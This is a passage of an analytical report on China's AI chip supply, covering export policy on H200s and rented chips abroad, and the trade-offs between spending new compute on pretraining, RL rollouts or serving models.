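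Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the serving capacity but only half of the peak 8-bit speed. Growth should slow, because the step from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. By the same model, Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, multiplies serving capacity per chip by about 2.2.

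The index estimates what the hardware could do and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Even if the H200 delivered its full predicted output, a GB300 would still be worth four H200s, more than the arithmetic suggests.

This hurts Chinese developers, who own mostly Huawei chips, H20s and older Nvidia models. The United States has not licensed Blackwell chips for China, so Chinese companies have to rent them abroad or smuggle them. China's share of the world's capacity for serving agents is therefore probably smaller than its roughly 10% share of computing power. The best response for a developer with older chips may be to serve a smaller model with a compact cache, as DeepSeek has done with V4.1-Flash.

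### Rollouts on weaker machines

Older chips are better suited to RL rollouts than to serving agents. A rollout on a mathematics problem starts from a short prompt and may grow to 32,000 tokens. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, its cache takes up about 28 MB, so thousands fit easily in memory. No user is waiting for the answer, so the developer can run large batches slowly. RL on long agent tasks loses some of this advantage because the caches are bigger.

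Rollouts can also run on groups of machines with only slow links between them. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and generates its attempts without help from the others. For a round of 160 million tokens, at 8 bytes each for the token itself and the probability the model gave it, the groups send back

160 million × 8 bytes ≈ 1.3 GB

After the update, each group needs the new weights. Sending 510 GB over a 10-gigabit connection, about 1.25 GB per second, takes just under seven minutes, and the group can keep generating with the old weights in the meantime. In pretraining, the chips have to exchange a similar amount of data at every step, often several times a minute, so a slow connection would leave them idle most of the time.

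The links between chips in each group still matter, because a large mixture-of-experts model spreads its blocks of weights over many chips and tokens have to move between those chips at every layer. A developer can run rollouts in several data centres, but each data centre needs a server or rack large enough to run the model well.

Generating RL rollouts on Ascend chips could greatly reduce the number of imported chips a developer needs. In the ScaleRL experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 GPUs to generate rollouts. If those 64 were H200s, a developer could replace them with about 77 Ascend 950DTs, judging by memory bandwidth alone, or perhaps two or three times that number after allowing for losses from software and smaller systems. The same RL run would then need only 16 H200s instead of 80.

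### What Chinese developers run on Chinese chips

Developers already divide the work roughly as the specifications suggest. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that many Chinese teams ran inference on Huawei's chips and kept their limited Nvidia supply for large training runs. They also reported that ByteDance and Tencent had both described such plans. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first trained entirely on Chinese chips.

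Newer evidence comes from job advertisements, which have to name the hardware that engineers will use. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six developers. One ByteDance advertisement sought an engineer to build the company's main inference system with CUDA and another Nvidia tool, so ByteDance still served customers on Nvidia chips. Another gave priority to people who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, a Chinese designer, for inference, training or communication between chips.

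Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for training, except to post-train large models or to train small ones. For example, Z.ai says in an advertisement that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues think the largest Chinese models have 10 to 100 times as many.

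The post-training exception fits the calculation above, since RL is mostly inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips as already running popular models but only beginning to train them.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, could be a more important exception. It has built a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights, close to the size of DeepSeek's V3. If Meituan pretrained it on Chinese chips, that would show that using different chips for training and serving is partly a choice. Wu and colleagues mention the model but don't say which chips Meituan used, so it isn't evidence against their guess.

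Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, not how many chips of each kind it has, and a company may advertise most for the systems that work worst. Still, the advertisements agree with what the companies' announcements, the visitors to the Shanghai conference and the DeepSeek transcript suggest.

### The H200 sales

The H200 sales of 2026 were meant to supply China with a large number of new chips. In December 2025, Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A rule published on 15 January 2026 put this into effect for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Officials would now judge each application individually instead of presuming they should refuse it.

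Financial Express lists the conditions of sale. Sales could not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers had to have procedures for following export rules. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the U.S. government collected a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

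Between December and May, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to figures that a House committee released in November, reported in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The approved chips alone would have added nearly a third to China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

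Eastland and Ford list some of the approvals in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent got permission for 150,000 chips, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, the full amounts requested for them. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of about 950,000 requested.

Beijing then held up the deliveries. By May, the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that each purchase needed separate approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

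It relaxed this position in July. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers. According to The Information, a technology news site that Feng cites, officials also told ByteDance and DeepSeek to expect approval, but buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

Analysts told Feng that the government meant to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. The specifications support this reading. An H200 has twice the arithmetic speed of a 950DT but only 1.2 times its bandwidth, and Nvidia's software advantage is larger in training, so companies would find it hard to justify importing chips for serving. The requirement in effect reserves imports for training and leaves serving to Chinese chips across the country. It also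 protects Huawei's sales, which may matter to the government as much as efficiency does.

Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips, up to 100,000 each, in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. By November, about 600,000 chips were waiting there, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In August, Tom's Hardware had reported 500,000, which it described as chips that Nvidia was holding.

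If the chips in Hong Kong could run, they would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, equal to two-thirds of Huawei's total output for 2026. Deliveries to the mainland are far smaller, and 10,000 chips for each of five companies would have added less than 2% to China's stock. Each company's share would still be useful for training, since a cluster of 10,000 H200s has about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

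Nvidia appears to have sold more chips than the companies received. For the three months to 25 October, it reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. Some buyers may have paid for chips that stayed in Hong Kong.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, including those the United States had approved. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia left the chips out of its sales forecast for the next quarter.

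### Training abroad and the November rule

Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which matters more than the H200 sales did. ChinaTalk estimates that rented and remote chips add 57% to the computing power inside China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, found that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%.

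Many of the chips Chinese companies rent are Blackwells in large clusters with fast links, which helps explain why these companies still train their best models largely abroad. Existing export rules mostly covered sales, so Chinese companies could still rent chips.

On 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced its halt, the Trump administration published a rule that narrows this route. According to Goel, the rule tightens the limits on shipping advanced chips to data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese companies have trained models, and adds requirements for data centres abroad that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies headquartered in China. Eastland and Ford describe the aim as blocking Chinese companies' access to AI processors overseas.

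The rule will probably affect pretraining more than any other use. The cluster for a large pretraining run would almost certainly count as a significant volume, while rollouts and serving can use small clusters in many places. Developers may still be able to rent those small clusters, depending on how officials define a significant volume.

Tighter limits on shipments mainly affect future capacity. Chips already in Malaysia stay there, though the new requirements may stop their owners from renting as many of them to Chinese customers. If so, developers will first lose the ability to grow, because each generation of frontier models needs a larger cluster than the last.

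With less capacity abroad, a developer that wants to keep pretraining can either take Nvidia chips in China away from other work or use eight to ten Huawei chips in place of each Nvidia chip. Cunningham's 49-day run on 50,000 Huawei chips suggests that the second option is possible, but it would occupy about 3% of Huawei's production for the year with one model.

The infrastructure for larger training runs on Chinese chips is still small. Epoch AI's *AI chips* cites Ben Cottier's estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of America's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

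### How many imported chips domestic chips can free

Domestic chips can help training even if they are used only for serving. By Cunningham's ratios, four Huawei chips can take over the serving work of one Nvidia chip, which the developer can then move to pretraining. The same four chips would replace only about half an Nvidia chip if used for pretraining directly, so moving serving to them adds about twice as much pretraining.

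Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 Nvidia chips and serves customers on another 10,000. If it buys 40,000 Huawei chips, it can serve the same customers on those and pretrain on all 20,000 Nvidia chips. Another 40,000 Huawei chips would not free any more Nvidia chips for pretraining, because none are still serving customers. The additional Huawei chips can serve more customers, generate rollouts, or do the pretraining work of 4,000 to 5,000 Nvidia chips.

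Domestic chips look sufficient to handle all of China's serving. ChinaTalk estimates separately, based on demand, that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, about 128,000 for a training cluster and the other 430,000 for serving users. Chinese-made chips already total about 904,000 H100-equivalents by rated speed. By that measure, they could handle all the serving twice over and leave every imported chip for training.

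In practice, Huawei's chips free fewer Nvidia chips. They perform worse than their rated speed suggests, and the minimum assumes that serving chips are busy 55% of the time, while the same estimate puts the average for the whole stock at about 20%. The chips also belong to many companies, so a cloud provider that moves its customers onto Huawei servers frees Nvidia chips for itself, and a small developer elsewhere gets none of them unless it can rent them in a single large cluster. ByteDance's advertisement for CUDA engineers suggests that a company with access to both still finds Nvidia's chips worth using for inference.

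Many of the imported chips that could move from serving to training are also of little use for pretraining. H20s make up about half of Chinese companies' legal purchases, measured in H100-equivalents, but they have 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed and are better suited to serving. Developers can also use them for RL, where their bandwidth makes them good at rollouts. Freeing an H800 or a smuggled H100 helps pretraining much more.

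Growth in demand uses up much of the rest. Huawei's 2026 output would add about 30% to China's total computing power, while the country's daily token use has been growing 3.7-fold a year. Better software and smaller models can absorb a large part of that growth, as DeepSeek's 2.75-fold gain on the 950DT showed. But a company whose traffic keeps growing may put every new Huawei chip into serving without moving any Nvidia chips out of it. The Huawei chips still protect training in that case, because without them the company would have to take Nvidia chips away from training or turn customers down.

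Domestic chips can therefore free at most as many training-grade Nvidia chips as a company now uses for serving and rollouts. For a company like ByteDance, which serves many people on Nvidia hardware, that could be many. DeepSeek already seems to reserve its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, so its 160,000 Ascends will mostly add capacity for serving and rollouts. It needs more Nvidia chips to pretrain a much larger model, but both H200 sales and the supply of rented chips abroad became less certain within two days in November 2026.

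## A worked example: 100,000 H200s spent three ways

Suppose a Chinese developer receives 100,000 H200s and uses all of them for one purpose for 90 days. Chinese regulators were willing to let one company keep at most about 100,000 in Hong Kong. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire considered a supply of 3 million H200s in 2026, or 750,000 for each of four companies. He estimated that xAI's Colossus, then the largest data centre, was equivalent to about 275,000 H200s, so a cluster of 100,000 would be a little over a third of its size.

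No developer has published a plan like this one. Figures credited to a source are that source's measurements or estimates, and the rest are calculated from the assumptions stated beside them. The example assumes that all 100,000 chips work for the whole period, that fast links connect them, and that the developer has enough electricity. The last assumption is demanding, because the H200's output per chip and per megawatt in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* implies that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, or 137 megawatts for all 100,000.

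In 90 days the chips provide

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

That much chip time costs between $264 million and $443 million at the hourly prices in SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, which range from $1.22 for the largest cloud companies to $2.05 for retail customers.

### Ninety days of pretraining

DataCrunch's *NVIDIA® H200 Instances and Clusters Available* lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second, close enough to 10¹⁵. At 35% utilisation, the run comes to

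100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This utilisation is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. DeepSeek's published chip-hours for V3 imply about 34%, so this level is achievable, but V3 ran on 2,048 chips. A cluster almost 50 times as large has more breakdowns and slower communication, which lower utilisation. At 15%, the same 90 days would give only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

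Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4's at about 5 × 10²⁶, including RL.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Size of the 90-day run by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 82 times |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (pretraining) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 28 times |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 13 times |
| Grok 4 (pretraining and RL) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about half |

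If half of Grok 4's total compute went to pretraining, the 100,000 H200s could match xAI's 2025 pretraining run. That would be a large step for DeepSeek, but it would not reach the current frontier. McGuire estimates that compute for frontier runs grows 4.2 times a year. If that rate has held, a DeepSeek run that finishes in early 2027 would be about a tenth the size of the largest runs.

It is also unclear what DeepSeek would build with 28 times V4-Pro's pretraining compute. If it scaled active weights and training text equally, each would grow 5.3-fold, to about 260 billion weights and 175 trillion tokens, and each token the model wrote would take 5.3 times as much arithmetic. If it reused V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, the model could have 1.4 trillion active weights. That is about 24 tokens per weight, close to the ratio that takes the least training compute to reach a given performance,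 although researchers fitted that ratio to models that use all their weights for every token. But each token the model wrote would then take 28 times as much arithmetic as V4-Pro's, and DeepSeek already had trouble serving V4-Pro.

### How many rollout tokens the chips can write

The number of rollout tokens depends on how fast an H200 runs a large model. In a March 2026 NVIDIA test, H200s running DeepSeek-R1 processed 2,316 tokens per second per chip while each user received 31 per second. The prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens long.

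That figure counts prompt tokens as well as output. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* prices "total tokens" on the same basis, and NVIDIA's May test of V4-Pro fits it too. In that test, 256 users each received about 10 tokens per second from eight chips. That makes 315 output tokens per chip, about half of the 600 that NVIDIA lists. For R1, half of 2,316 is about 1,160 output tokens per second, so the infusion could write

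100,000 × 1,160 × 86,400 ≈ 10 trillion tokens a day

Other measurements give quite different totals. The team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in December 2025, up from about 1,500. According to a later vLLM article, this is decode throughput, which excludes the work of reading prompts. This omission matters little for rollouts, which have short prompts.

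| Test on H200s | Tokens per second for each user | Output tokens per second per chip | Output of 100,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, R1-type model | not given | 2,200 | 19 trillion |
| NVIDIA, R1 | 31 | about 1,160 | 10 trillion |
| NVIDIA, V4-Pro | 10 | about 300 | 2.6 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis, V4-Pro | 26 | about 155 | 1.3 trillion |

V4-Pro uses only a third more active weights per token than R1, but it generates far fewer tokens per chip, probably because its weights leave an H200 server little memory for caches. The tests also used different software.

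Better software might raise all of these figures, but the H200 has been out for a while. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that results for a single H200 server had not improved in four months, and thought those results were already close to the theoretical peak. The vLLM team got its gains partly by spreading one model over many servers, so developers that can link their servers well have more to gain.

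### Updates take half the chips

The cluster would write 10 trillion tokens a day only if every chip wrote rollouts, but RL also has to update the model on those tokens. An update takes about six operations per active weight for each token, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for R1. At 25% utilisation, one H200 can train on about 1,130 tokens per second. That is almost exactly as fast as it writes them, so the developer would use half of its chips for writing rollouts and half for updates, and would train on about 5 trillion tokens a day.

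Khatri and colleagues gave 80% of their chips to rollouts. The share is lower for R1 because NVIDIA's test setup generates tokens unusually fast. With V4-Pro at 300 tokens per second, rollouts would take about three-quarters of the chips, and the developer could train on only 1.9 trillion tokens a day.

For R1, writing and updating together use about 17% of the chips' peak speed, within the 5 to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL. Over 90 days that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half what the pretraining run gets from the same chips.

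DeepSeek has disclosed much smaller RL runs. R1-Zero's took 101,000 H800-hours, about as much chip time as the 100,000 H200s provide in one hour. The RL budget for V3.2 was at least 266,000 hours, an amount the H200s would provide in less than three hours. Over 90 days, they would provide more than 2,000 times the chip time of R1-Zero's RL and up to 800 times that of V3.2's.

It could not spend all this on one run like R1-Zero's. A model that writes 31 tokens per second needs 17 minutes to finish a rollout of 32,000 tokens. If each update waits for the longest rollouts, 90 days allow about 7,600 updates, however many chips there are. To use all the compute, each update would need about 58 billion tokens, or 5.8 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, while the largest batch in the ScaleRL runs was 2,048 rollouts. Overlapping the rounds would allow more updates, but they would train on rollouts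 from older versions of the model.

Tasks would run short too. DeepSeek made about 85,000 agent tasks for V3.2. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens, the new chips could run every task more than 1,100 times a day. Chips would no longer limit the developer's RL, so it would need far more tasks or would have to divide the chips among many runs in different fields. It could also apply RL to a much larger model, which needs more compute per token.

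### How many users and agents the chips can serve

At NVIDIA's speeds for R1, each H200 can generate answers for about 37 people at once, so 100,000 of them can serve about 3.7 million. A speed of 31 tokens per second per user is realistic for a commercial service, since Patel and colleagues found that a mid-range provider of R1 delivered about 35.

The number of people served in a day depends mostly on the length of the answers. With 500-token chat answers, 10 trillion tokens make 20 billion answers, enough for 2 billion people who each ask ten questions a day. With 10,000-token reasoning answers, they make 1 billion, enough for 100 million people. Demand rises and falls, and in its estimate of China's needs, ChinaTalk assumes serving chips are busy 55% of the time, which would reduce the totals to 1.1 billion and 55 million people. If the developer served V4-Pro at the speed in NVIDIA's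 test, it could give long answers to about 14 million people.

Reasoning may also reduce capacity because some customers won't wait for long answers, and faster answers use much more chip time. At 31 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes more than five minutes. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* tested prompts of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000. An H200 processed 1,388 tokens per second in total when each user received 30 per second, 982 at 50 per second, and only 249 at 100 per second. Answering about three times as fast would therefore cut a developer's capacity by more than 80%. Rollouts avoid this problem because no customer is waiting for them.

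Agents need a different calculation because they read much more than they write. In SemiAnalysis' test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 models, with the same long prompts, an eight-chip H200 server handled about 30 requests at once at 30 tokens per second each. The 100,000 chips could therefore run about 375,000 agents at once, or about 9 million agent-hours a day. At that speed, an agent writing without interruption produces 108,000 tokens an hour.

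That total could be too high or too low. Agents pause while their tools run, so a chip can handle more agents than simultaneous requests, and the server can read most of an agent's history from its cache. But DeepSeek's live requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, about 12 times as many as in the test, and their caches take up much more memory. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test, AgentX, that replays recorded coding sessions with their pauses, shared history and subagents. It counts whole sessions instead of single requests, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

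### When RL beats pretraining

The comparison depends on how much each use improves the model. By Ord's rates, which come from OpenAI's charts and some older estimates, 1,000,000 times more RL compute gives about the same gain as 100 times more pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in pretraining therefore matches about a thousandfold increase in RL, and doubling pretraining matches about 2³ = 8 times more RL.

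Let P be the chip time the developer now uses for pretraining, R the chip time it uses for RL, and X the chip time of the infusion. Adding X to pretraining multiplies P by 1 + X/P. Adding X to RL multiplies R by 1 + X/R. RL is the better choice if

1 + X/R > (1 + X/P)³

If the infusion is as large as the pretraining budget, the right-hand side is 8, so X/R must be more than 7. Spending the new chips on RL is then better only if RL now gets less than one-seventh as much chip time as pretraining.

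For a very small infusion, the right-hand side is close to 1 + 3X/P, and RL wins if R is less than a third of P. This is the same as the 3:1 split between pretraining and RL in Ord's suggested ratio. For infusions in between, and for larger ones, the condition simplifies to

R/P < 1 ÷ (3 + 3x + x²)

where x is X/P.

| Infusion, relative to the pretraining budget | RL wins if it now gets less than this share of pretraining's chip time |
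|---|---|
| Very small | 33% |
| One-tenth | 30% |
| Half | 21% |
| Equal | 14% |
| 10 times | 0.8% |
| 28 times | 0.1% |

The threshold falls because the gain from RL depends on how many times RL compute has doubled. The first new chips may double it several times, but each later chip adds less, and soon new chips would add more in pretraining.

Suppose a developer uses 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and its new chips add as much compute as it already uses for pretraining. Its RL share is just below the threshold, so putting all the new chips into RL is slightly better than putting them all into pretraining. The first option would multiply RL compute by 11, which is worth the same as 2.2 times as much pretraining, while the second would double pretraining. Splitting the chips is better than either, since putting 43% into RL and 57% into pretraining is worth the same as 2.7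 times as much pretraining.

If RL already used as much compute as pretraining, the same number of new chips would only double RL compute, which is worth about as much as 1.3 times more pretraining compute. The developer should then put all the new chips into pretraining. RL would still have half as much compute as pretraining, more than the one-third it gets in the 3:1 split.

Serving can be measured on the same scale if the developer uses the chips to let its model think longer. By Ord's rates, 1,000 times as much thinking is worth 100 times as much pretraining. Suppose the developer serves customers with as many chips as it uses for all its training, as Epoch AI's rule suggests. The new chips would then allow 1.9 times as much thinking per answer for the developer at 10%, worth about 1.5 times as much pretraining, and 1.5 times as much thinking for the one at parity, worth about 1.3 times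 as much pretraining. Longer thinking is the least valuable of the three uses for the first developer and about as valuable as RL for the second, but the scale doesn't measure the value of serving more people.

### DeepSeek is a different case

The 100,000 chips are about equal to the 2025 pretraining budget of a company like xAI, and about 28 times DeepSeek's pretraining budget for V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's RL is still around 10% of its pretraining, as it was for V3.2, putting all the chips into RL could multiply its RL compute by about 280. By Ord's rates, that is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by only about 6.6, while using the chips for pretraining would multiply it by 29. So even a company with very little RL should not put this many new chips into RL alone.

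DeepSeek should not put everything into pretraining either. If a quarter of all its training compute went to RL and the rest to pretraining, the gain would equal that from about 90 times more pretraining, almost a full GPT generation. This estimate is rough at best, because it assumes that both lines stay straight over long distances, that DeepSeek can find enough text and tasks, and that it can serve the resulting model.

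The thresholds are in chip time, and using FLOP instead can reverse the answer. If pretraining runs at 35% utilisation and RL at 17%, a developer whose RL takes 10% as many FLOP as pretraining already uses about 21% as much chip time for RL as for pretraining. That is above the one-seventh threshold, so extra chip time equal to its pretraining budget would do more in pretraining. A developer can avoid this mistake because it knows its own chip-hours, but outsiders who read a percentage in a technical report often can't tell which unit it is in.

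### If RL works better than Ord estimated

Epoch AI thinks a better recipe could give RL twice the slope that Ord estimated. Doubling pretraining would then be worth a 2.8-fold increase in RL instead of an 8-fold one. The threshold would rise from 14% to 55% for an infusion equal to the pretraining budget, and from 33% to 67% for a very small one.

The slope could also be lower, for instance near a model's ceiling or on work that a program can't check. The next table shows how much pretraining would have to increase to match the effect of an infusion equal to the pretraining budget.

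| RL now, relative to pretraining | Use of the new chips | RL slope halved | Ord's slope | RL slope doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All to pretraining | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | All to RL | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
| 10% | 57% to pretraining, 43% to RL | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Equal | All to pretraining | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Equal | All to RL | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
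| Equal | Half to each | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |

The conclusion for the developer at parity still holds. Pretraining beats RL in all three columns, and RL would need more than three times Ord's slope to overtake it. If the slope were twice Ord's, the developer could divide the chips equally and do about as well as with pretraining alone.

The developer at 10% can safely conclude that RL should get a substantial part of the new chips. The stronger claim, that RL should get all of them, is fragile because pretraining alone would be as good as RL alone if the slope were just 13% lower than Ord's. The 57:43 split comes within 10% of the best possible result at every slope in the table, so a developer that doesn't know its own slope can use it without much risk.

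The choice is least certain between 14% and 55%, where Ord's slope favours pretraining and the doubled slope favours RL. Many developers may be in this range. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably not far off. Developers can measure the slope by training a small model with different amounts of RL, though the ScaleRL experiments showed that short trials can make the wrong recipe look best.

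DeepSeek's choice between the two extremes also reverses. With the doubled slope, putting all 100,000 chips into RL would be worth about 43 times more pretraining, compared with 29 times from putting them all into pretraining. But RL would have to keep improving the model at the same rate through a 280-fold increase, and in the published experiments the gains levelled off long before that. A split remains the better choice with either slope.

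Most of the error in these results probably comes from Ord's rate between pretraining and the other uses, which is the least reliable of his rates. An error in that rate has the same effect as an error in RL's slope, because the break-even depends only on the ratio between the two.

### When each use starts to pay

Serving brings in revenue from the first day. In 90 days, the 100,000 H200s could generate 900 trillion output tokens of R1's quality. At $0.60 per million, DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1-Flash, those tokens would bring in $540 million if all of them were sold, or about $300 million if the chips were busy 55% of the time. Both figures exclude revenue from input tokens, but the lower one still falls within the $264 million to $443 million range for the cost of the chip time. A developer that trains instead therefore gives up roughly as much revenue as the chip time costs.

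RL takes longer to produce a return, but its gains can arrive in stages, as they did when DeepSeek updated V4-Flash after about three months. The developer can also release a partly trained version if it needs one sooner. Preparing enough tasks could take longer than the training itself.

Pretraining takes longest, because after the 90-day run the developer still has to fine-tune the model and apply RL before customers can use it. A new recipe also needs trial runs before pretraining starts.

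The chips are free again once a pretraining run ends, which shortens the wait. Suppose the developer already has 100,000 chips serving customers, and the new chips double its pretraining compute. By Ord's rates, the new model needs only 1/2.8 as much thinking to give answers of the same quality. If it also has 1.4 times as many weights, each token takes 1.4 times as much compute, so an answer takes about half as much as before. The new chips move to serving on day 90, and other chips do the post-training, which takes another 90 days. From day 180, the developer can serve twice as many people as it could have if the new chips had gone to serving at the start. It makes up for the answers lost during pretraining in another 45 days, about seven and a half months after the chips arrived.

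That calculation assumes that customers want more answers of the same quality. Most will probably want better ones, in which case a better model may increase the need for serving chips, especially after RL, which tends to make answers longer.

Even a moderate increase in the length of the model's reasoning could use up the new chips. If RL made the model reason twice as long, serving the same number of people would take 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, and the developer would have to move all the new chips into serving just to keep its customers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, falling costs would offset the doubling in four or five months, though this would take longer on a fixed stock of H200s. RL could also make the model good enough for work it could not do before, which would bring in new customers and longer tasks.
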